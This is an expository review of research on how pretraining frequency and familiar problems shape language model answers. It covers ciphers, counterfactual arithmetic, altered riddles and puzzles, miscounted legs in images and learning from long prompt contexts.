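The second test was to train a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the correct answers came from those documents. But the test removed every mention of a fact, so it doesn't show what would happen if the fact appeared a hundred times instead of a thousand.

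*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that changes the frequencies themselves. It used questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil is about fifteen times as large, but the training text of the open OLMo-2 models mentions France three times as often. The researchers trained small models from scratch on some of this text, with example comparisons added, and tested them repeatedly during training. At first the models tended to pick whichever country they had seen more often. Later they favoured a position in the question, such as the country named first. They started to choose by size only after that, and only if there were enough examples. When the comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the training text, the models never learned to choose by size, but 0.1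 per cent was enough.

Chan and colleagues then selected the training text so that every country appeared about equally often. The early preference for familiar countries became much weaker, and the models learned to compare sizes sooner. The countries' sizes were the same as before, so these changes can't be due to rare countries being harder to compare.

Choosing the more familiar country is a reasonable guess for a model that knows nothing about areas, because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). But the small models kept this preference even after learning about areas. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some stages were missing for some models and tasks. For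 these larger models, they only observed the stages and didn't change the training text.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

In 2022, the long-tail results seemed to show that models hadn't learned the rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend at the time that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give a different picture of recent models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. For 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they tested separately whether a model had stored each fact and whether it could recall it. To test storage, they gave the model the article up to the point where the answer appears, then had it continue the text or asked it a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played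 there).

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least viewed fifth. The difference in recall was much larger. With reasoning mode off, the model recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. With reasoning mode on, it recalled about 96 and 83 per cent. None of the questions needs several steps of reasoning, so writing more text probably helps the model to retrieve the fact.

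Page views only approximate how often a fact appears in training text, and Wikipedia leaves out the most obscure facts. Still, the result makes wrong answers about rare subjects harder to interpret, because a model that names the capital city as an obscure official's birthplace may have the right town stored.

A model can answer a question correctly when a person goes by one name and wrongly when the same person goes by another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions about people and other subjects under different names in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. It also answered "actor" for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when his surname had one wrong letter. "Actor" looks like a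 common answer for occupations, though two examples aren't enough to establish that. In general, aliases and abbreviations often changed whether the answer was right, but small changes in spelling made little difference.

For the models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues counted how often each subject appeared under any name and how often it appeared under the name used in the question. Both counts predicted accuracy, but weakly. For the largest OLMo 2 model, the correlation with accuracy was 0.06 for the subject count and 0.08 for the name count, each with the other held constant. Each count therefore explained less than one per cent of the variation in accuracy that the other left unexplained. The two counts overlap, so these figures understate their joint effect. Even so, the steep curves from averaging thousands of questions are a poor guide to whether a model will get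 a particular question right.

### One cipher, probable and improbable messages

Another way to separate rarity from difficulty is to use a task where the same simple rule works for every input. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested five models on eleven tasks, most of which had such a rule. The clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet.

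The message "Fgnl urer!" was written with a shift of 13. To decode it, we move each letter back 13 places, continuing from Z if we run past A. F, the 6th letter, becomes S, the 19th. G, the 7th, becomes T, the 20th. N, the 14th, becomes A, the 1st, and L, the 12th, becomes Y, the 25th. That gives "Stay", and the same steps turn "urer" into "here". These steps don't depend on what the message means, so anyone who follows them can decode a message that reads "Here stay!" just as easily.

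GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded 13 per cent correctly when the answer was an improbable sentence, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" McCoy and colleagues made the improbable sentences by replacing some words with unlikely ones and shuffling the result. They didn't test people on these messages. A person might slow down on a scrambled sentence, since the next word is harder to guess, but could still decode it correctly by working letter by letter.

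In one message, the correct answer said that people's names were "chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". With a shift of 13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq". The encoded words differ by one letter, and the message contained the correct one. For sentences altered in this way, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more familiar sentence more often than the correct one.

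With less common shifts, GPT-4's output was sometimes unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor, written with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be, that is the question", and continued quoting Shakespeare. The Bayesian account would predict this when the input provides almost no usable evidence, leaving only the prior.

*Rashid* (2026) describes similar behavior in a newer model, GPT-5.1, on a harder cipher. The model received enciphered text without being told the cipher or the language. The original was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, but the model consistently guessed English. English is a reasonable guess for a solver who can't break the cipher, so this shows a strong default more than a failure to follow a known rule.

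### Task, input and output

In such a test, the output, the input or the task can be improbable. The output is the correct answer, and its probability is how likely that text is in general. The input is the text the model has to work on. The task is the kind of operation, and its probability depends on how often the training text contains examples of it. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in some of the comparisons by McCoy and colleagues.

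| What varies | Test | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Decode a message (shift of 13) | 51% | 13% |
| Output | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output | Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encode a message (shift of 13) | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translate into common or rare Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

Comparing encoding with decoding helps separate the effects of input and output probability, because the readable sentence is the input when encoding and the output when decoding. Output probability mattered in nearly every case. Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, but all five models were much worse at giving the birthdays of public figures with less probable names. A model can apply a rule such as reversing a list to words it has rarely seen, but there is no rule for working out a person's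 birthday from their name.

The shift cipher again gives the best evidence that the frequency of the task itself matters. A shift of 13 is popular online as a way to hide spoilers, and it occurs over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, which is no more complicated. A shift of 13 does have one advantage, because 13 is half of 26 and moving the letters in the wrong direction still gives the right answer, but that can't explain the results for other shifts. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages for each of the three most common shifts, 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3 per cent for any other shift, though a shift of 2 can hardly be more difficult than a shift of 3.

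Some of the other comparisons are less convincing. All five models were much better at making acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, which acronyms rarely use, but picking out second letters may also be harder regardless of training. Pig Latin allows a closer comparison. It moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", but people disagree about words that start with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". Models generally translated more accurately into the common versions than into the rare ones, even though the versions differ by at most one letter in words that start with a vowel and are identical for all other words.

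McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks and improbable answers are harder for language models, not impossible. GPT-4 decoded many more messages when it wrote out its steps, but rare tasks and improbable answers were still harder for it. It also seemed to do much better when it could write and run a program, which shifts letters regardless of whether the result is a likely sentence.

### What changed with a reasoning model

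After OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, the same group repeated some of the tests on it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 did much better than the earlier models on many of these tests, but its accuracy on the shift cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable.

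The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared at first, perhaps because the tests had become too easy, so the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden message was improbable, o1 was better at decoding it with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

The researchers also compared how many tokens o1 used, which can reveal a difference when accuracy is too high to show one. OpenAI didn't show users the model's reasoning, but it did report how many tokens the reasoning took. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens for improbable answers. In the original cipher test, its accuracy was nearly the same for shifts of 12 and 13, but it used far more tokens for 12, the rarer shift.

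Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these tests on the models of 2026, so GPT-4's percentages are probably a poor estimate of how often a current model would decode such messages wrongly. A rerun should count tokens as well as mistakes, since a model could get nearly every message right and still need more tokens for the improbable ones.

### Rewording exam questions

If a model has learned a question along with its answer, changing the wording might make the answer harder to find. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested this with 100 questions in six subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each question: a paraphrase, and an indirect version that described a person or thing instead of naming it. Six models averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy on the original questions, 56.4 per cent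 on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the indirect versions.

The indirect wording lowered accuracy most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, compared with 2.1 in history. Reddy and Karmakar connect this to how much of the material is on the web. They had searched the web for a separate sample of MMLU questions and flagged those whose wording and correct answer both appeared in the results. Among related subjects, they flagged 67 per cent of the philosophy questions and 44 per cent of the professional accounting questions.

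The match is too loose to be good evidence of reliance on familiar wording, because philosophy and the ethics test are different subjects, as are accounting and law. The match doesn't hold by broad category either. Science and mathematics had the highest share of flagged questions, at 18 per cent, yet accuracy in mathematics fell by only 5 points. The samples are also very small, with about 17 questions per subject for the rewording and nine for the web search. The averages by subject imply an overall drop of 11.5 points, but the averages by model imply 7.0, and DeepSeek-R1 got only 29 per cent of the original questions right, barely better than guessing. That suggests something went wrong in the testing or scoring.

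In a much larger experiment, Calderon and colleagues compared two wordings of the same factual questions, keeping the names in both, and found no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. Indirect reference removes the name, so the model first has to work out who or what the question is about. That extra step could lower accuracy even if the model had never seen the original question. Nishida and colleagues' results also suggest that names matter more than phrasing. For now, the rewording study is a reason to test the connection with web exposure, using exposure figures for the same questions that researchers reword.

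### When the probable answer is right

Someone who read that names were "chanted for security reasons" would probably suspect a typing error and change "chanted" to "changed". In ordinary messages, that correction would usually be right, but the cipher tests can't show how often preferring probable text helps.

Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied a related question in *When are likely answers right?*, testing open models with up to about 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, mostly with reasoning mode off. They measured the probability a model assigned to its whole reply, given the question. Unlike the prior, this probability depends on the details of the question and the wording of the reply, but a strong prior for an answer should still raise it.

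Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable replies were usually more likely to be correct, especially on mathematics problems. The main exception was a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions, such as keeping to a required format. On that benchmark, models that had only been pre-trained were less often right when their replies were more probable. Zenn and Geiping suggest one possible explanation, that these models have trouble telling a likely reply that obeys the instructions from a likely reply that ignores them. Fine-tuned models showed a small positive relation between probability and correctness on the same benchmark.

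When Zenn and Geiping compared 32 replies to the same question, the relation between probability and quality mostly vanished. The more probable replies were better for some questions and worse for others, with no difference on average except in mathematics. A high probability is therefore a reasonable sign that the model can handle a question, but a poor way to choose between its answers to it.

Probability tended to be a better guide to correctness when more of the 32 replies were correct, although this varied a lot between questions. For combining several replies into one answer, giving every reply an equal vote generally worked better than giving the more probable replies more weight.

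## Altered versions of familiar problems

The frequency studies compare different facts, numbers or messages, so the rare ones may be harder for some other reason. Comparing a well-known problem with an altered version reduces this risk and helps show whether a model recalled the answer or worked it out. A model that answers the original cowboy riddle by saying the horse is called Friday could have done either. If the cowboy leaves on Monday instead, a model that still gives that answer has probably recalled it.

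A model may do worse on an altered problem because the change made the problem harder, but then its wrong answers should vary. If most of them match the well-known answer to the original problem, the model is probably falling back on that answer.

### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to whole tasks. They tested models on 11 tasks, including addition, programming and chess, first with the usual rules and then with one rule changed. They called the changed versions counterfactual tasks. In one, the models had to work out what a program would do in a language identical to Python except that list numbering starts at 1 instead of 0. In another, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting squares.

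For addition, the change was the number base. In base 10, we carry when a column reaches ten. In base 9, we carry when it reaches nine, and there is no digit 9. To add 27 and 45 in base 9, we start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine with three left over. We write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 73. Anyone who carries at ten out of habit will get 72.

When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it got 98.2 per cent of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6 per cent in base 9. To check that it had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues also asked it which number follows a given number in base 9, and it got 90 per cent right. In the chess task, it always gave the correct new starting positions for the knights and bishops, but its accuracy in judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8 per cent with the usual setup to 53.6 per cent with the altered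 one, where guessing would get 50 per cent.

Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, but this doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's lower accuracy. Sums in base 8 are longer still, yet GPT-4 did better on them, getting 60.2 per cent right. Base 8 is more common in text because programmers use it. Worked examples in the prompt also helped. One example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 to 97.3 per cent, and sixteen raised its accuracy in base 9 to 88.4 per cent. A model could hardly learn to add from sixteen sums, so GPT-4 must have had much of the skill already. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

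These models date from early 2023, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest. The accuracy figures also don't show how many of GPT-4's errors came from carrying at ten.

### Riddles without the trick

The riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues records the kind of mistake each model made. They collected thirty riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle asks which is the largest of "circle, square, or triangle", and the answer is the triangle, because the word has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. Another riddle describes something that has keys but can't open locks, which is a piano. In the altered version it has keys and can open locks, so a locksmith is a good answer.

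Nine models answered each of the sixty questions ten times, giving 5,400 replies. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded them, and its grades agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240. The main results use generous grading, which accepts any listed answer that makes sense. For example, a model could suggest, unnecessarily, that the cowboy's horse was named after a weekday and still be marked correct if it also said that he really did leave on Monday.

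The models got 84.9 per cent of the real riddles right on average, but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. In 90.8 per cent of their mistakes on altered riddles, they answered as if there were a trick. The researchers also gave 100 adults three real and three altered riddles each, to answer on paper with no time limit. The adults did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5 per cent of them right, compared with 50.5 per cent of the real ones.

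| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Real riddles recalled nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
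| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The last column comes from the memorisation check, in which the models had to complete the real riddles. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, but a stronger model might both remember more and reason better. Fascendini and colleagues therefore also compared individual riddles, allowing for overall differences between models and between riddles. When a model's continuation was one standard deviation closer to the original, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model that started with a 50 per cent chance on each, that would mean about 59 per cent on the real riddle and 43 per cent on the altered one.

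Recall went with better answers to the original riddles but worse answers to the altered ones. This is good evidence that memory of the riddle gets in the way, because if recall were only a sign of general ability, it should go with better answers to both. However, this is only a correlation, since nobody changed what the models had memorised. The effect is also modest. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86 per cent of the altered ones right, so a model can recall a riddle and answer the altered version correctly.

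### How far the riddle results go

Reasoning mode was off for all nine models, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. This left the models almost no room to count the days before answering. The people they were compared with could take as long as they liked. The study doesn't show how often the same models would be misled by an altered riddle with reasoning mode on.

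The altered questions also still sound like riddles. Nine of the thirty ask how something is possible, and another seven end with "What am I?" Asking how a man who arrives on Sunday and stays one night can leave on Monday suggests that something needs explaining, so it is natural to look for a trick. People mostly took the same questions literally, so the wording doesn't rule out a literal answer. But each person saw a mixture of real and altered riddles, and an obviously easy one may have warned them that some had no trick. The models saw each question separately, so they had no such warning.

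The comparison is also less even because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle. This makes sense for the real riddles, where they wanted to see people work out the trick. But for the altered ones, it removes the people who might have given the old answer from memory. We don't know how well someone who knows the cowboy riddle well would do on the Monday version.

Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that it is rational to assume a trick if nearly all riddles in the training text have one. They reply that the label doesn't matter, because the models still don't evaluate whether the content calls for a trick. I think this goes too far. The models used inventive reasoning in 82.7 per cent of their replies to real riddles and 49.7 per cent of those to altered ones. If they had ignored the content, the two figures would be about the same. The changed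 words seem to have provided evidence against a trick, which was strong enough to overcome the models' expectation of one in some cases but not others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3 per cent of its replies to altered riddles, compared with at least 36 per cent for each of the other models. So not every language model does this when it answers quickly. The study doesn't show what Google did differently, and Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro got fewer than half of the altered riddles right.

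### Hard puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on 97 well-known puzzles, each with small changes that made it trivial. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

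The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting reduces two of the counts by one and increases the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For everyone to end up maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The same goes for the other colours. The differences between 13, 15 and 17 are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these is a multiple of 3.

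The altered version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered "yes", but it did so by using the calculation with multiples of 3 and noting that it no longer rules out maroon. It never mentioned the simpler method of pairing them off. A grader who checked only the final answer would have missed how much of the old solution o1 reused.

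Reasoning models also lost accuracy, but less than most of the others. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6 per cent on the original puzzles to 74.2 per cent on the trivial ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8 to 62.9 per cent. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, fell from 75.3 to 19.6 per cent. On 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer that was almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle.

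To find out whether the models could handle the easy problems at all, Malek and colleagues put 64 of them into new words. The chameleons became fans of three football clubs, with new numbers but the same easy way out. These are some of the scores on those 64 problems:

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
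| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| OpenAI o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison did better when the problems were reworded. The riddle study lacks this control, which is the best evidence here that familiar wording lowers accuracy, because the logic of the problem stays the same. But the gain is often small. For o3 it is about three problems out of 64, and on this subset o3 did no worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Several models also still got more than a quarter of the reworded problems wrong, although the answers should be obvious. Perhaps they still recognised the chameleon puzzle when it was rewritten about football fans, or perhaps they make mistakes on such problems for reasons unrelated to a famous puzzle.

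*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop using 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The strongest of the 11 models tested were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants. Telling the models to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how large the gap is for the strongest models of late 2026.

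### Mathematics problems turned around

Changing a number in a mathematics problem changes the answer but usually not the method. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems so that the method would change too. Suppose a problem says that four apples cost 3 euros each and asks for the total, which is 12 euros. The reversed problem gives the total and the price per apple, and asks how many apples there are. A language model wrote the reversed problems and checked that each had only one solution.

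Sometimes a model answered the reversed problem with the answer to the original, which the researchers call answer anchoring. In one case, the original answer was 20 and the correct answer to the reversed problem was −1. The model worked out that 100 − 101 = −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20. The left-hand side is 99, and it's hard to see where the 20 came from if not the original answer.

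The behaviour in this example is rare. Across twenty open models, between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent of replies contained the original answer, depending on the set of problems. The rate reached 5.7 per cent in a cruder version that left the original question in the prompt next to the new one, but there a model might simply have answered the wrong question. In many cases, reversing the problems didn't lower accuracy. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Gemma3-12B's accuracy rose from 14.3 to 46.4 per cent.

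Anchoring was more common on older sets of problems, which models are more likely to have seen in training. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive, which seems about right. The original answer appears in the reversed problem as one of the given numbers, like the 12 euros above, so a model could copy it by mistake without having memorised it. A wrong answer can also match the original by chance, and this is more likely on school problems, whose answers are often small whole numbers, than on AIME problems, whose answers can be any whole number up to 999.

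Another recent result seems to suggest that models rarely fall back on remembered facts when a document contradicts them. *MemoReason* (2026) kept the familiar names in factual documents, changed the numbers and dates, and asked questions whose answers had changed as a result. For four models, a wrong answer was the original fact between about 2 and 3 per cent of the time.

The researchers calculated this rate for each question and averaged it over all questions, counting those that the model always answered correctly as zero. This makes the rate lower than an average over only the questions that the model got wrong. If a model made mistakes on a tenth of the questions, and 30 per cent of its wrong answers to those were the original fact, the reported rate would be 3 per cent. The result shows that this kind of failure was rare overall, but the original fact may still be common among the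 mistakes. It may also matter that a document states the new facts outright, perhaps several times, while an altered riddle often depends on one word.

### Counting legs

The right answer can be much easier to see in a picture than in a puzzle. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five models that accept images, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many legs each animal had. The models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but were right about the altered ones 2.12 per cent of the time on average.

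That perfect score doesn't prove the models can count legs, because a model that recognises a puma can say "four" without looking at them. The wrong answers are more informative. Vo and colleagues also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar images, and in about 76 per cent of all replies to altered images, the models gave the answer the researchers had predicted from the usual version. Overall accuracy was 17 per cent, rising to 38 per cent when the researchers removed the backgrounds, which suggests that the surroundings help to trigger the usual answer. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent, so parts of the test are hard for them too.

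*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with easier pictures. It has 554 pairs of images, each with a normal picture and one in which the number of some part is wrong, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers are small, because models count less accurately when there are more things to count. Sixteen models, choosing from four possible answers, got 91.6 per cent right on the normal images and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People got 98.9 and 97.5 per cent, but those scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people for each image, and a single person would probably make more mistakes.

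In about 77 per cent of their mistakes on altered images, the models gave the usual number. If they were just bad at counting, their mistakes should be spread more evenly over the three wrong options. They gave the usual number more often when something had been removed, such as one leg of four (about two thirds of the time), than when something had been added (22 to 36 per cent).

The 2 and 50 per cent results aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models have improved by that much since 2025. In the earlier test, the models had to produce the number themselves, and every altered animal had just one extra leg. *CounterCount* provides four options to choose from and includes changes as obvious as a giraffe with five heads.

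**Information that the models underuse.** Alzahrani and colleagues also tested whether the models fail to see the altered part or see it but don't use it. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models seem to get the usual number from recognising the animal in the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, presumably because it made the animal harder to recognise.

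They then looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its input when it produces a token. The parts to be counted received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20 per cent in Gemma-3-4B. When the researchers increased the attention to those parts in 14 open models, accuracy on altered images rose by 3.3 points. Increasing attention adds no information to the image, so the models must already have had some of the information they needed.

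But 3.3 points is a small part of a 42-point gap, and it may be slightly too high because it comes from choosing the best of 12 settings for each model. Vo and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the models have the information. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the part of the model that processes images, and it identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy. So at least for legs, the problem seems to arise after the image has been processed.

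**Newer models and reasoning mode.** The most recent commercial models tested in *CounterCount* are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which came out in June 2026. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal images, 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, got 64.6 per cent on the altered images. Reasoning mode was off in these tests. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

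Vo and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as models reasoned more, then fell. The extra reasoning may not have caused the fall, since models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest. Either way, written steps seem to help less with these pictures than their effect on arithmetic or ciphers would suggest. This may be because a model that hasn't properly used what is in the picture can write "let me count the legs" and then list four.

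### When the change looks like a mistake

With any altered version of a famous problem, a wrong answer may come from a reasonable guess that the question contains a mistake. Suppose a hundred people send the cowboy riddle with Monday at the end, and eighty of them have misremembered it while twenty mean exactly what they wrote. Answering with the horse would satisfy most of them, but the experimenter is one of the twenty and marks it wrong. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones.

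*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an example of a model openly reinterpreting a question. In the original puzzle, a pair of rabbits breeds and the population grows each month according to the Fibonacci numbers. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so there are only ever two of them. A model without reasoning mode gave this answer. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but dismissed it as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and went back to the Fibonacci numbers. Here, as in the case of −1 and 20, writing out its reasoning let the model argue its way back to the common answer.

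A model that overlooks a changed word and a model that deliberately corrects it give the same final answer, so scores can't distinguish them. Rewording the puzzle, as Malek and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish them either. A story about football fans doesn't look like a misquoted puzzle, so a model that had been correcting supposed mistakes would do better on it too. It would help to check whether the response mentions the change, since someone who suspects a typing error can point it out or answer both versions. Malek and colleagues report that models sometimes gave nearly the whole solution to the original puzzle without acknowledging that the question was different. That fits overlooking the change better than correcting it, but a model could also correct the puzzle without saying so.

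A more direct test is to tell the model that the change is intentional. Alzahrani and colleagues told the model that some images had been altered and that it should count only what it saw. Accuracy on the altered images rose from 49.5 to 53.8 per cent. Vo and colleagues found that asking models to rely only on the image made little difference. For pictures, a mistaken guess about what the user wants explains only a small part of the failures.

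The riddle study didn't include such an instruction, so we can't say the same about text. It would be easy to repeat the study with a sentence in the prompt saying that every word is intentional. If the models then got most of the altered riddles right, the original result would mainly reflect how they interpret odd questions. If they still answered with the horse, the typing-error explanation would be much harder to defend.

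## Material and problems that training did not cover

An altered riddle can look like a misquoted one, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to answer the original. If a prompt instead sets out the laws of an invented country and asks for a verdict, there is no well-known version to restore, and the model has to learn the laws from the prompt. It can still fall back on a common answer, for example by deciding the case as a real court would.

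### Learning from documents in the prompt

Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench, a large test of context learning, in February 2026 (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026). Experts prepared 500 contexts (documents or collections of data to put in the prompt) and wrote 1,899 tasks based on them. The contexts include legal systems, game rules, product manuals and experimental results. They average about 10,000 tokens, and each took about 20 hours of work. About half of the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier tasks in the same context.

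The experts made the content new in three ways. They invented some of it, such as a country's case law or a programming language. They altered existing material, such as historical events or scientific definitions. They took the rest from specialised or very recent documents that models had probably seen little of. An altered definition contradicts what a model has learned, as an altered riddle does, while a manual for a new product mostly adds to it. Dou and colleagues break the scores down by subject and length but not by these three methods, so we can't tell whether models do worse when a context contradicts their training.

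To check that the tasks depend on their contexts, the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1, which solved 0.9 per cent of them. With the contexts, it solved 23.7 per cent of the full set, the best result among ten models in reasoning mode, which averaged 17.2 per cent. Nearly all of GPT-5.1's successes must therefore have come from using the contexts.

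The control provides less information about the individual parts of each answer. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a list, and the lists average about 17 items. Without the context, a model could meet many of these from general knowledge and still fail the task. Later models may also have trained on the tasks, which are now public, so researchers would have to repeat the control for each new model.

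GPT-5.4 had raised the best score to 27.9 per cent by 24 May 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The strongest models of late 2026 came out after that and may well score higher. The score is also hard to compare with human performance, because nobody has measured how well people do. The experts who wrote the contexts already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to understand the contexts.

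The tasks are hard partly because the contexts are long. Most models solved roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but 5 to 10 per cent of those with contexts over 32,000. Models also did better when the context stated the rules. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on applying written regulations. On tasks where models had to find a pattern in data or work within a simulation, they averaged 11.8 per cent, about six points lower than on the other tasks.

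Everyday material is no easier. The tasks in *CL-bench Life* (2026) use group chats, personal notes and activity logs, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 19.3 per cent. In one task, a book club changes the date and place of a dinner over a long chat, and the model has to work out the final plan and who arranged it. Scores didn't depend strongly on length, and in group chats the models often confused who was who. A model can make that mistake without falling back on anything it learned in training.

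### Ignoring the context and misusing it

Dou and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in failed answers. A model ignores the context when its answer leaves out or overlooks information in the context, and misuses the context when its answer applies the information wrongly. The last three columns of the table give the share of failed answers with each kind of mistake.

| Model | Tasks solved | Context ignored | Context misused | Wrong format |
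|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

An answer can contain several mistakes, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. GPT-5.1 must have both ignored and misused the context in at least 17 per cent of its failed answers. The better models tended to ignore the context less often, but they misused it about as often as the others.

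When a model falls back on a common answer, the mistake should mostly be counted under "ignored", since the model answers as if the new information weren't there. But that column also includes answers that leave something out. Separating the two would require checking whether each mistake matches what the model writes without the context. The mistakes in the misuse column are harder to explain by a strong prior alone, because the models picked up the new information but applied it incorrectly. A familiar rule could still have influenced how they applied it.

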